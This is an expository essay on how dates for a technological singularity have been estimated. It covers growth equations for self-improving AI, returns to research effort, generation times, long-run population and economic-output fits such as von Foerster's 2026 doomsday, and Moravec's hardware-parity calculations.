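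Moravec doubted his own first assumption, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened the link to *V* = *W*², the infinity remained, but with *V* = *W* growth became exponential. Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he looked for the border between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. He tried a quantity whose growth rate rises only with its own logarithm, *dx/dt* = *x*(1 + log *x*). It grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from 1, *x* reaches about 6 after one unit of time, 600 after two and 190 million after three, but it is finite at every date.

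The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a coming singularity, thought a rule of this kind was the plausible one. According to Ord, Kurzweil believed long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

### Where the finite date comes from

Most later models use a simpler equation. Let *A* be some measure of how capable AI systems are, and suppose that it grows at the rate

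*dA/dt* = *kA^p*,

where *k* and *p* are constants. Ord writes the exponent as *r*, but economists use that letter for a different number, returns to research effort, so *p* is safer here.

The exponent *p* determines how long each doubling takes compared with the last. When *A* doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, but *A* grows 2^*p* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before.

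If *p* = 1, every doubling takes the same time and *A* grows exponentially: *A* = *A*₀*e^kt*, where *A*₀ is the starting value. If *p* is below 1, the doublings get longer. At *p* = ½, for example, *A* eventually grows as the square of time. If *p* is above 1, the waits shrink by a constant factor, and an endless series of such waits has a finite sum. At *p* = 2 each wait is half the last, as in the example that Ord credits to Solomonoff, and the solution is

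*A* = *A*₀ / (1 − *kA*₀*t*).

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kA*₀), so *A* has a finite-time singularity there. Some researchers have also fitted this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, to world population and output.

For any *p* above 1, *A* becomes infinite after 1/((*p* − 1)*g*) years, where *g* is its annual growth rate at the start. If *A* starts out growing at 10% a year, this takes 10 years when *p* = 2, 100 years when *p* = 1.1 and 1,000 years when *p* = 1.01. A small error in measuring *p* can therefore move the date by centuries.

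### Returns to research effort

In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney soon objected that Moravec's equations left out diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more researchers, so knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power. Someone replied that such exercises in effect reinvented fifty years of economic research on growth, which is where current models start.

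*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

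Once AI systems could do research at an expert level, many would be available from the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could generate about 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way and assume that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as today's.

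To describe what this workforce would achieve, they use an equation common in the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

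The ratio *r* = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When growth is steady, software improves *r* times as fast as the research workforce grows. If the workforce grows by 10% a year and *r* = 1.4, software improves by about 14% a year. Better software does not increase the number of human researchers, but after full automation, software that is 14% more efficient can run 14% more automated researchers on the same chips. Their work improves software by nearly 20%, and each later round of growth is larger still. If *r* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last.

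The algebra agrees. If *E* is proportional to *A*, the equation becomes

*dA/dt* = *cA*^(1 + λ − β),

which has the form *kA^p* with *p* = 1 + λ − β. So *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1, but they are usually different numbers. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for instance, *r* is 1.6 and *p* is 1.3. They are easy to confuse because β happens to be close to 1 in the best-known estimates, which makes both about 1.39.

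Those estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI. Their central values for *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that better software now doubles training efficiency in 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about nine doublings, or seventeen months, progress is ten times as fast as today. In the equation, the infinitely many doublings that remain take less than two more months in total.

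The table applies the same method to other values of *r*, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| Returns to research effort (*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Months until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 21% longer | never | 123 |
| 1.0 | the same | never | 45 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 | 26 |
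| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 | 18 |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 | 10 |

The first row is there because the data do not rule it out. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress slows down. But every row assumes that progress starts at today's pace. If millions of expert-level AI researchers joined a company that employs a few thousand people, the first doubling would probably take much less than 4.5 months, even with *r* below 1.

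### Why generation time matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a system could use each gain the moment it appears. In practice, developers build a system, use it to help build the next, and wait for the next to be ready. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

Suppose each round of self-improvement takes three months and a system of capability *A* builds a successor of capability *A* + *A*². Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after fifteen months, more than three million. The continuous version, *dA/dt* = *A*² with three months as the unit of time, reaches infinity after three months. The sequence never reaches infinity, because a finite time contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

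Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, and infinitely many rounds would take forever. If the *n*th round takes 1/2^*n* years, all of them together take one year. Ord's theorem requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite sum and the gains in capability to add up without limit. Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If rounds shorten as 1/*n*, there is no finite-time singularity even if each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If they shorten as 1/*n*^1.01, there is one even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*.

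The example that Ord credits to Solomonoff passes this test, because faster machines shorten the rounds themselves. Chan and colleagues' efficiency model does not include rounds, so it cannot show whether they would shorten. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as when an AI system rewrites the instructions and tools around itself, but he expects these to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Longer loops include designing a better training process, which takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips, which takes decades.

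He therefore expects a different curve, which starts as exponential growth driven by human researchers. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. When generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and later flattens as systems approach some ceiling. While the growth rate is climbing, the curve may look like a hyperbola, but extending that hyperbola to the point where it becomes infinite would give a false date.

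This also limits what anyone can conclude from early signs. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30%, *A* would be growing faster than any exponential, yet this could continue forever without reaching infinity. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than growth rates alone about how far the acceleration could go.

### A range of dates

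A single date is also misleading because discoveries arrive irregularly, and if a few early ones are late, everything after them is late too. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) rebuilds the model of Chan and colleagues with improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies software quality by a fixed factor and makes the next one likely to come sooner.

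With the central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Li and colleagues say this is an illustration and not a forecast. The calculation starts from full automation, ignores limits on computing power and data, and treats λ and β as known.

Randomness doesn't change the threshold, so reaching infinity is still certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise. It does change the date, by an amount that depends on the size of a typical improvement. If progress consists of many 1% improvements, the chance delays cancel out, and 90% of outcomes fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles the quality of software, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months, with a mean of 19. For tenfold improvements, it is 6.9 to 57 months. Nobody knows which case is closest to real AI research, because it is unclear what should count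 as one improvement.

In this model, the uncertainty about the date shrinks as the date approaches, but only in proportion to the time remaining, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter exactly. With doubling-sized improvements, the 90% range for the remaining time is always about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. When a doubling is expected to take a month, the range is about two to seven months, and when it is expected to take a week, the range is about two to seven weeks.

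That makes it difficult to prepare. For a twelve-month response to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, it must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration starts at 4.5 months, so a response begun on the day of full automation would have only an 86% chance of being ready.

Recognising the acceleration also takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and exactly what acceleration to look for. With a 5% risk of error, this observer needs to see nine improvements, each a doubling, to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. By then 17.3 months have passed on average, and between 0.85 and 2.8 months are left before the singularity. If each improvement is only 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, but about ten months remain. Real observers would know less, which somewhat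 supports Vinge's view that the singularity would come as a surprise.

Uncertainty about *r* matters more than chance. When Li and colleagues spread *r* over the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, it has a 74% chance of being above 1. In those cases the median wait is about 17 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. The average wait is infinite because values of *r* barely above 1 make the wait extremely long.

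They also test a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Any delay, however short, removes the infinity for every value of *r*, as one would expect from Ord's theorem. Growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay and the central estimates, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so the number of digits needed to write *A* doubles about twice a year.

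### Obstacles to the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that its defenders assume a long period of accelerating growth, an extraordinary claim, without equally strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold back all the others, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. He adds that large increases in computing resources have often brought much smaller increases in what the systems can do.

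The equations already account for some of this, since the exponent β stands for ideas becoming harder to find and *r* compares it with the growth of the workforce. Keeping Moore's law going took ever more engineers, and the supply of people grows slowly, whereas the supply of AI researchers would grow as their own research succeeded. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1, so the question is how much progress would happen first.

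Thorstad's criticism of the evidence is stronger. Ho and Whitfill themselves wrote in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly alongside the workforce. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If some of the software progress also depended on growing computing power, the true *r* is lower than the estimates.

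The estimated λ of 1.40 suggests that this may have happened. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way, whereas a value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and there would be no acceleration, although re-estimating with λ capped at 1 would probably change β too. Most estimates also err in the other direction, because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. The evidence favours *r* above 1, but not strongly enough to rely on.

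**Computing power for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists have a formula for output that depends on two inputs which can only partly replace each other. When its parameter ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits output however plentiful the other is. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The formula gives a limit of about that size, 2⁵ = 32, if labour and computing power have equal weights. That limit rules out infinitely fast progress, but it would still allow a year of software progress at today's pace in about twelve days.

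The size of experiments may set a harder limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the few available data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, which weakens the case for this limit, but such experiments may reveal little about the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

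AI developers have relied heavily on internet text as training data, but the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, they have found a substitute in problems whose answers a computer can check. Models attempt the problems and learn from the results. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI system can make a change and measure the effect. In biology, slow and costly experiments may delay progress. An intelligence explosion that relied on checkable tasks could therefore produce systems that are far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others.

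Tasks that resist automation limit how much research can speed up. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research would be only ten times as fast, even if everything else took no time. The share of work left to people must keep shrinking for research to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research in which fast enough progress in automation overcomes this limit, but they know of no data showing which tasks will be hard to automate. In September 2026 they judged that the gains from automation were still too small for an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

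The largest training runs can take three months or more, which is the kind of minimum generation time Ord has in mind. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that developers could keep shortening training runs, because better algorithms have already made runs and experiments more efficient, and that they can also improve an existing model without retraining it from the beginning. Both approaches reduce the minimum time between generations but don't eliminate it. A developer who trained each model for a week could still complete fifty-two generations in a year, compared with four at three months each.

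### Why the Singularity does not need an infinity

Vinge's definition combines a greater mind with the failure of people's models, and both are possible at finite levels of capability. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so that ten years of progress happen every year. Someone in 2016 with only twelve months to prepare for the AI of 2026 would have been badly unprepared, even though the progress made in that decade was finite.

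The exact shape of the curve makes little difference to the date. A hyperbola, a double exponential and a fast exponential can all reach the same finite level within a few months or years of each other, and they differ most after that. In the table, software becomes a thousand times as efficient between ten months and about ten years after full automation. The obstacles could lengthen that, but it is short compared with the time most people alive today have left. Whether they see the Singularity depends more on when full automation begins, which has to be estimated from other evidence. Millions of expert-level researchers working faster than people would arguably amount to weak superhumanity from the first day of full automation, whatever the value of *r*.

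A model's measure of progress could reach infinity without the Singularity occurring. The models mostly measure efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers of a given quality the same chips can run, so Ord describes the result as a labour explosion. Running more copies of a mind does not necessarily produce a more intelligent one. Some other measures can also reach infinity without superhuman intelligence. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making any, but a system that never fails at routine office work may still be less intelligent than the people who use it.

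## Dates drawn from long-run population and economic growth

The models of self-improvement start when machines take over research, but they do not predict when that will happen. An older method does not involve machines. Researchers fit a curve to centuries of human population or economic output and extend it to the year in which it becomes infinite. If growth has always sped up as humanity became larger, the next great acceleration may be close, whatever causes it.

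### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with a date for its title: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026. They reasoned that most animals compete harder as their numbers rise, which slows their growth. But people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster than a small one. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola:

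*N* = 179 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the population in billions and *t* is the year. Each time the remaining years halve, the population roughly doubles. The typical error over the two millennia was about 7%. The authors calculated that Napoleon, with the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They gave their own date a margin of 5.5 years either way.

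Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster wanted to draw attention to the speed of population growth and did not believe the population would become infinite. The article recommended holding the average family to just over two children.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth the formula requires |
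|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. It fell below the prediction soon afterwards.

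The population growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and had halved by 2020, as Roodman noted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Under the formula, growth would have passed 2.1% in about 1980 and kept rising. Instead, women in most of the world had fewer children as living standards rose. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. Even if doomsday were postponed by the 5.5-year margin of error, the formula would still give about 33 billion people today.

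The failure shows that a trend can appear to hold long after it has ended. Anyone who compared only population totals would have seen no problem for a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the hyperbola. He assumed that for most of history, better technology fed more people without making them richer, so population rose in line with technology. He also assumed that everyone has some chance of coming up with a useful idea. Any number of people can use the same idea, such as a method of ploughing, without keeping others from using it, so a larger population improves technology faster for everyone.

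In simplified form, let *P* be population and *A* technology. If technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to *P*, and *P* is proportional to *A*, then

(1/*P*) *dP/dt* = *gP*,

where *g* is a constant. Twice as many people grow at twice the rate. This is the same hyperbolic equation that appears in models of self-improving AI, with people in place of software.

The feedback loop works only if every link holds, and in the twentieth century extra output stopped producing extra people. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson describes growth models in which population does not respond to output. Under these models, there is no reason to expect growth to have increased since 1880, and it hasn't. The same models allow growth to become faster than exponential if extra output does produce extra people.

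AI could restore the broken link, because a richer company can buy more artificial researchers without waiting for children to grow up. Li and colleagues wrote, a month before von Foerster's date, that hyperbolic growth is back "as a hypothesis about software". Kremer's mechanism therefore gives some support to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't provide a date, because that would depend on when machines can do the work of people, which can't be predicted from population figures.

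### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two models to a version of world economic history that Hanson compiled. The best-fitting hyperbola becomes infinite in 2004 and has an average error of 10%. Three periods of exponential growth, each with its own fixed doubling time, fit the history better, with an average error of 1.7%.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Year it became dominant |
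|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson treated the growth of animal brains as the growth mode before hunting, with maximum brain size doubling about every 34 million years. Each mode was roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If growth speeds up by a similar factor in the next mode, the world economy will double every one to two weeks.

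To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumed that industry would multiply world output by the same factor as an earlier mode had. Using the factors for farming and hunting gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in May 2000. Using the factor for brain growth gave 2072. When he counted only the growth of each mode while it was dominant, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. A simpler model with four exponentials gave dates from 1963 to 2162. These estimates all come from nearly the same data, so they differ because of the choice of what to hold constant.

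Hanson also tested the method using only data up to 1900. He estimated almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put its mid-transition around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. Even so, he thought the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The later version quoted in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* says only that it "could see" one.

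Growth since then provides another test. Hanson explained the slower growth when he wrote by saying that the world was still in the middle of a long transition to the industrial mode. His formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year at the transition's midpoint in 2020. In Roodman's figures, output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Either the transition is behind schedule or the industrial mode is slower than Hanson thought. It is hard to tell which, because there are so few earlier transitions to learn from.

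### Dates from world output

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette looked for the same pattern in population, economic output and stock-market indices. In 2001 they published a common critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. In a passage that Roodman quotes, they write that mathematical singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", as when a substance changes phase. They did not expect anything to become infinite. On their reading, the date marks the end of the old pattern, and faster growth, stagnation or collapse could follow.

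Roodman built the most careful model of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He used estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The first estimate is $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, based on four million people living on $400 a year each, and the last is $73.6 trillion.

In Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power of about 0.55, so doubling the size of the economy makes it grow about 1.46 times as fast. Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward into later growth. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it has not done so by AD 5000. Starting from 10,000 BC, the median year of explosion is 1527. Starting from actual output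 in 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

Standard growth theory avoids such explosions partly by assumption. In the economist Robert Solow's model, technology improves at a fixed rate that the economy does not affect. Roodman instead lets the economy invest in technology. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all double in one generation. Twice the inputs, used twice as efficiently, produce four times the output. The next generation can invest four times as much, so every input triples and output rises ninefold. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes this as evidence that the long-run path is unstable and might end in either explosion or collapse.

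The range of 2031 to 2063 is narrower than the evidence justifies. It accounts for the randomness of history and uncertainty in the parameters, but it assumes that the equation is correct, which Roodman's own tests cast doubt on. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations based on earlier data, and all four figures since 1990 were unusually low.

*Hyperbolic growth*, a post reproduced on gwern.net, lists doubling times for world output that show the same slowdown. The doubling that ended in AD 1000 took a thousand years. Later doublings took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the 15-year doubling ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

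This slowdown could delay the date by decades. On a smooth curve that becomes infinite in 2047, output would now be growing at about 8.5% a year, but the actual rate is roughly 3%. If growth started from 3% today and accelerated according to Roodman's exponent, output would become infinite in 61 years, around 2087. A participant in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reached a similar conclusion by arguing that slow periods tend to persist, so the current one should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

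### How reliable is the ancient record?

Most of the apparent acceleration before 1500 depends on figures that nobody recorded at the time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological data that he thought economists had not yet used, and found almost no evidence that growth in the Industrial Revolution continued an old hyperbolic trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well.

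He also questioned Kremer's mechanism. With some methods, estimating one of its main parameters from newer data removes the hyperbolic growth. And the history of agriculture suggests that innovation mattered less to early growth than Kremer's model assumes.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Garfinkel was right about the data but that this mattered less than it appeared to. The standard figures show faster growth from AD 1 to 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 could account for that difference, and the real error may be larger. Christiano accepted that this removed one piece of evidence for steady acceleration. But three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. The exponentials also fit poorly after 1500, when the data are best and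 growth clearly accelerated.

In a reply on the forum page of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too specific a claim. In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size, an exponent of 1, but any exponent above zero eventually leads to infinity. Roodman agreed that the data were very bad, and he thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in separate episodes, possibly all of them in the past.

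Roodman's objection bears on whether the equation has a singularity, but the date still depends on the exponent. Starting from 3% growth, the equation reaches infinity in 33 years with an exponent of 1, 61 years with 0.55 and 333 years with 0.1. Unreliable ancient data therefore weaken any particular date more than the general claim that growth has accelerated. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event, the record gives no date.

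These curves contain no information about the technology that would cause the next acceleration, so connecting them to Vinge's singularity requires separate evidence about AI. Someone in 1700 with a perfect record of past growth could not have predicted the steam engine from it. Hanson's table would be the same if nanotechnology, rather than thinking machines, caused the acceleration. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause, but he bases this on progress in computing, not on his output figures.

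### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern economic data. He defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. Whether it happens depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch from one input to another when relative prices change.

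If computers keep getting cheaper, the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour. If it is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their budgets on computers, which help to make more and better computers, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, spending shifts towards the scarce human labour that computers can't replace, and improvements in computers matter less and less. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let capital improve by 10% a year, and growth became explosive after about seventy years.

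He compared six predictions of this theory with US data.

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but critical level only around 2100 |
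| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slowly falling ratio of capital to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology taking over the capital stock | A rising share, still far from dominant | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured computing gains raising productivity in other industries | No broad increase through 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly becoming cheaper. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from them, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The final version of his paper, published in 2021, reached the same overall conclusion.

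These tests are better evidence about the economy of 2015 than about the date of a singularity. The data end before companies began using modern AI systems. Nordhaus extended the two positive trends at their past rates, although the theory he was testing predicts that such trends speed up. His threshold was also 20% growth, and a mind greater than any human's could exist for years before growth reached that rate.

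### Cheaper computing and growth in 2026

Computing has already become much cheaper without changing the growth rate much. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Jones as saying that a desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power it once did. Yet long-run US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Perhaps it took all the great inventions of the last 150 years to maintain that pace.

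The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks demand is the explanation. In October 2026 he reposted a 2005 review of one of Kurzweil's books because its argument about computing costs seemed relevant again. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) said nearly all the claims of the current debate had already appeared in the review. He restated the argument on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, writing that what matters is how much more computing people buy when its price falls.

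Suppose people spend 2% of their money on computing. If the price halves and they buy twice as much, they still spend 2%. As long as this continues and the quantity of computing grows by 40% a year, computing adds 0.8 percentage points a year to economic growth. Computing's share of spending and its contribution to growth both shrink if people buy less than twice as much when the price halves, and both rise if they buy more, in which case computing could eventually dominate the economy. Quiggin says that for decades purchases have roughly doubled each time the price halved, so computing's share has stayed roughly constant.

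The reply is that earlier computers did some tasks and left the rest to people, while a sufficiently general AI could do all of them. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that standard growth models usually predict an explosion if capital can replace labour very effectively, because more machines then produce more output, which pays for more machines. Nordhaus illustrates the difference between partial and full automation with an aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

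Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents would take over the economy. He considers it slightly more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, but adds that no one can tell for sure. So the disagreement is mainly about whether AI will become general enough to replace most labour. Past spending on computers cannot settle that question. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years. Growth was roughly constant for most of the twentieth century as that automation continued.

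Growth forecasts for the next decade or so differ widely. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Anthropic has published scenarios with annual growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, the last with 12% of workers unemployed. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They also write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect it to affect output only after long and variable delays.

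If they are right, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence against an early Singularity. A greater-than-human mind could start work in a laboratory years before businesses reorganised around it, and GDP would not rise until someone sold what it produced.

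## Dates drawn from the growth of computing power

Vinge based his own dates on computer hardware, which he expected to match the brain before anyone built a human-equivalent mind. He allowed that someone might build such a mind on weaker hardware by letting it think slowly, but he called this far-fetched.

A forecaster who uses this method estimates how many calculations a brain performs each second, extends the past growth of computers, and finds the year in which the two meet:

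year of parity = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain ÷ computer).

The fraction measures how far the computer falls short, and its logarithm is the number of doublings needed to catch up.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec first estimated the brain's power in the 1970s by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits, and got about a trillion (10¹²) a second. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people found this horribly pessimistic, because the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for twenty years.

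Moravec (1998) used a different method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and got a figure a hundred times higher. He started from the retina, a piece of nerve tissue whose function is simple enough to imitate in software. About a million fibres leave it, each signalling an edge or a movement in one part of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to produce each such signal, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

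Moravec used chess to support this figure. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that share, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

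Moravec's estimate allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he accepted was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that efficient programs could reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do without copying each cell. If the details inside single neurons matter to thought, the computing power required could be far higher.

### A worked example

Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing, because he did not expect the first computer with enough power to become the first artificial mind. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the power he thought necessary, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to spend that on imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

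According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a $1,600 Apple laptop could do more than 500 MIPS in 1999, which is about 300 MIPS per $1,000. If matching a brain takes 100 million MIPS, $1,000 of computing must become about 333,000 times as powerful, which takes 18.3 doublings. The table starts from the beginning of 1999 and uses the three growth rates Moravec reported: a doubling every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every twelve months in the late 1990s.

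| Power needed to match a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 MIPS | 2007 | 2011 | 2015 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2017 | 2026 | 2035 |
| 100 billion MIPS | 2027 | 2041 | 2055 |

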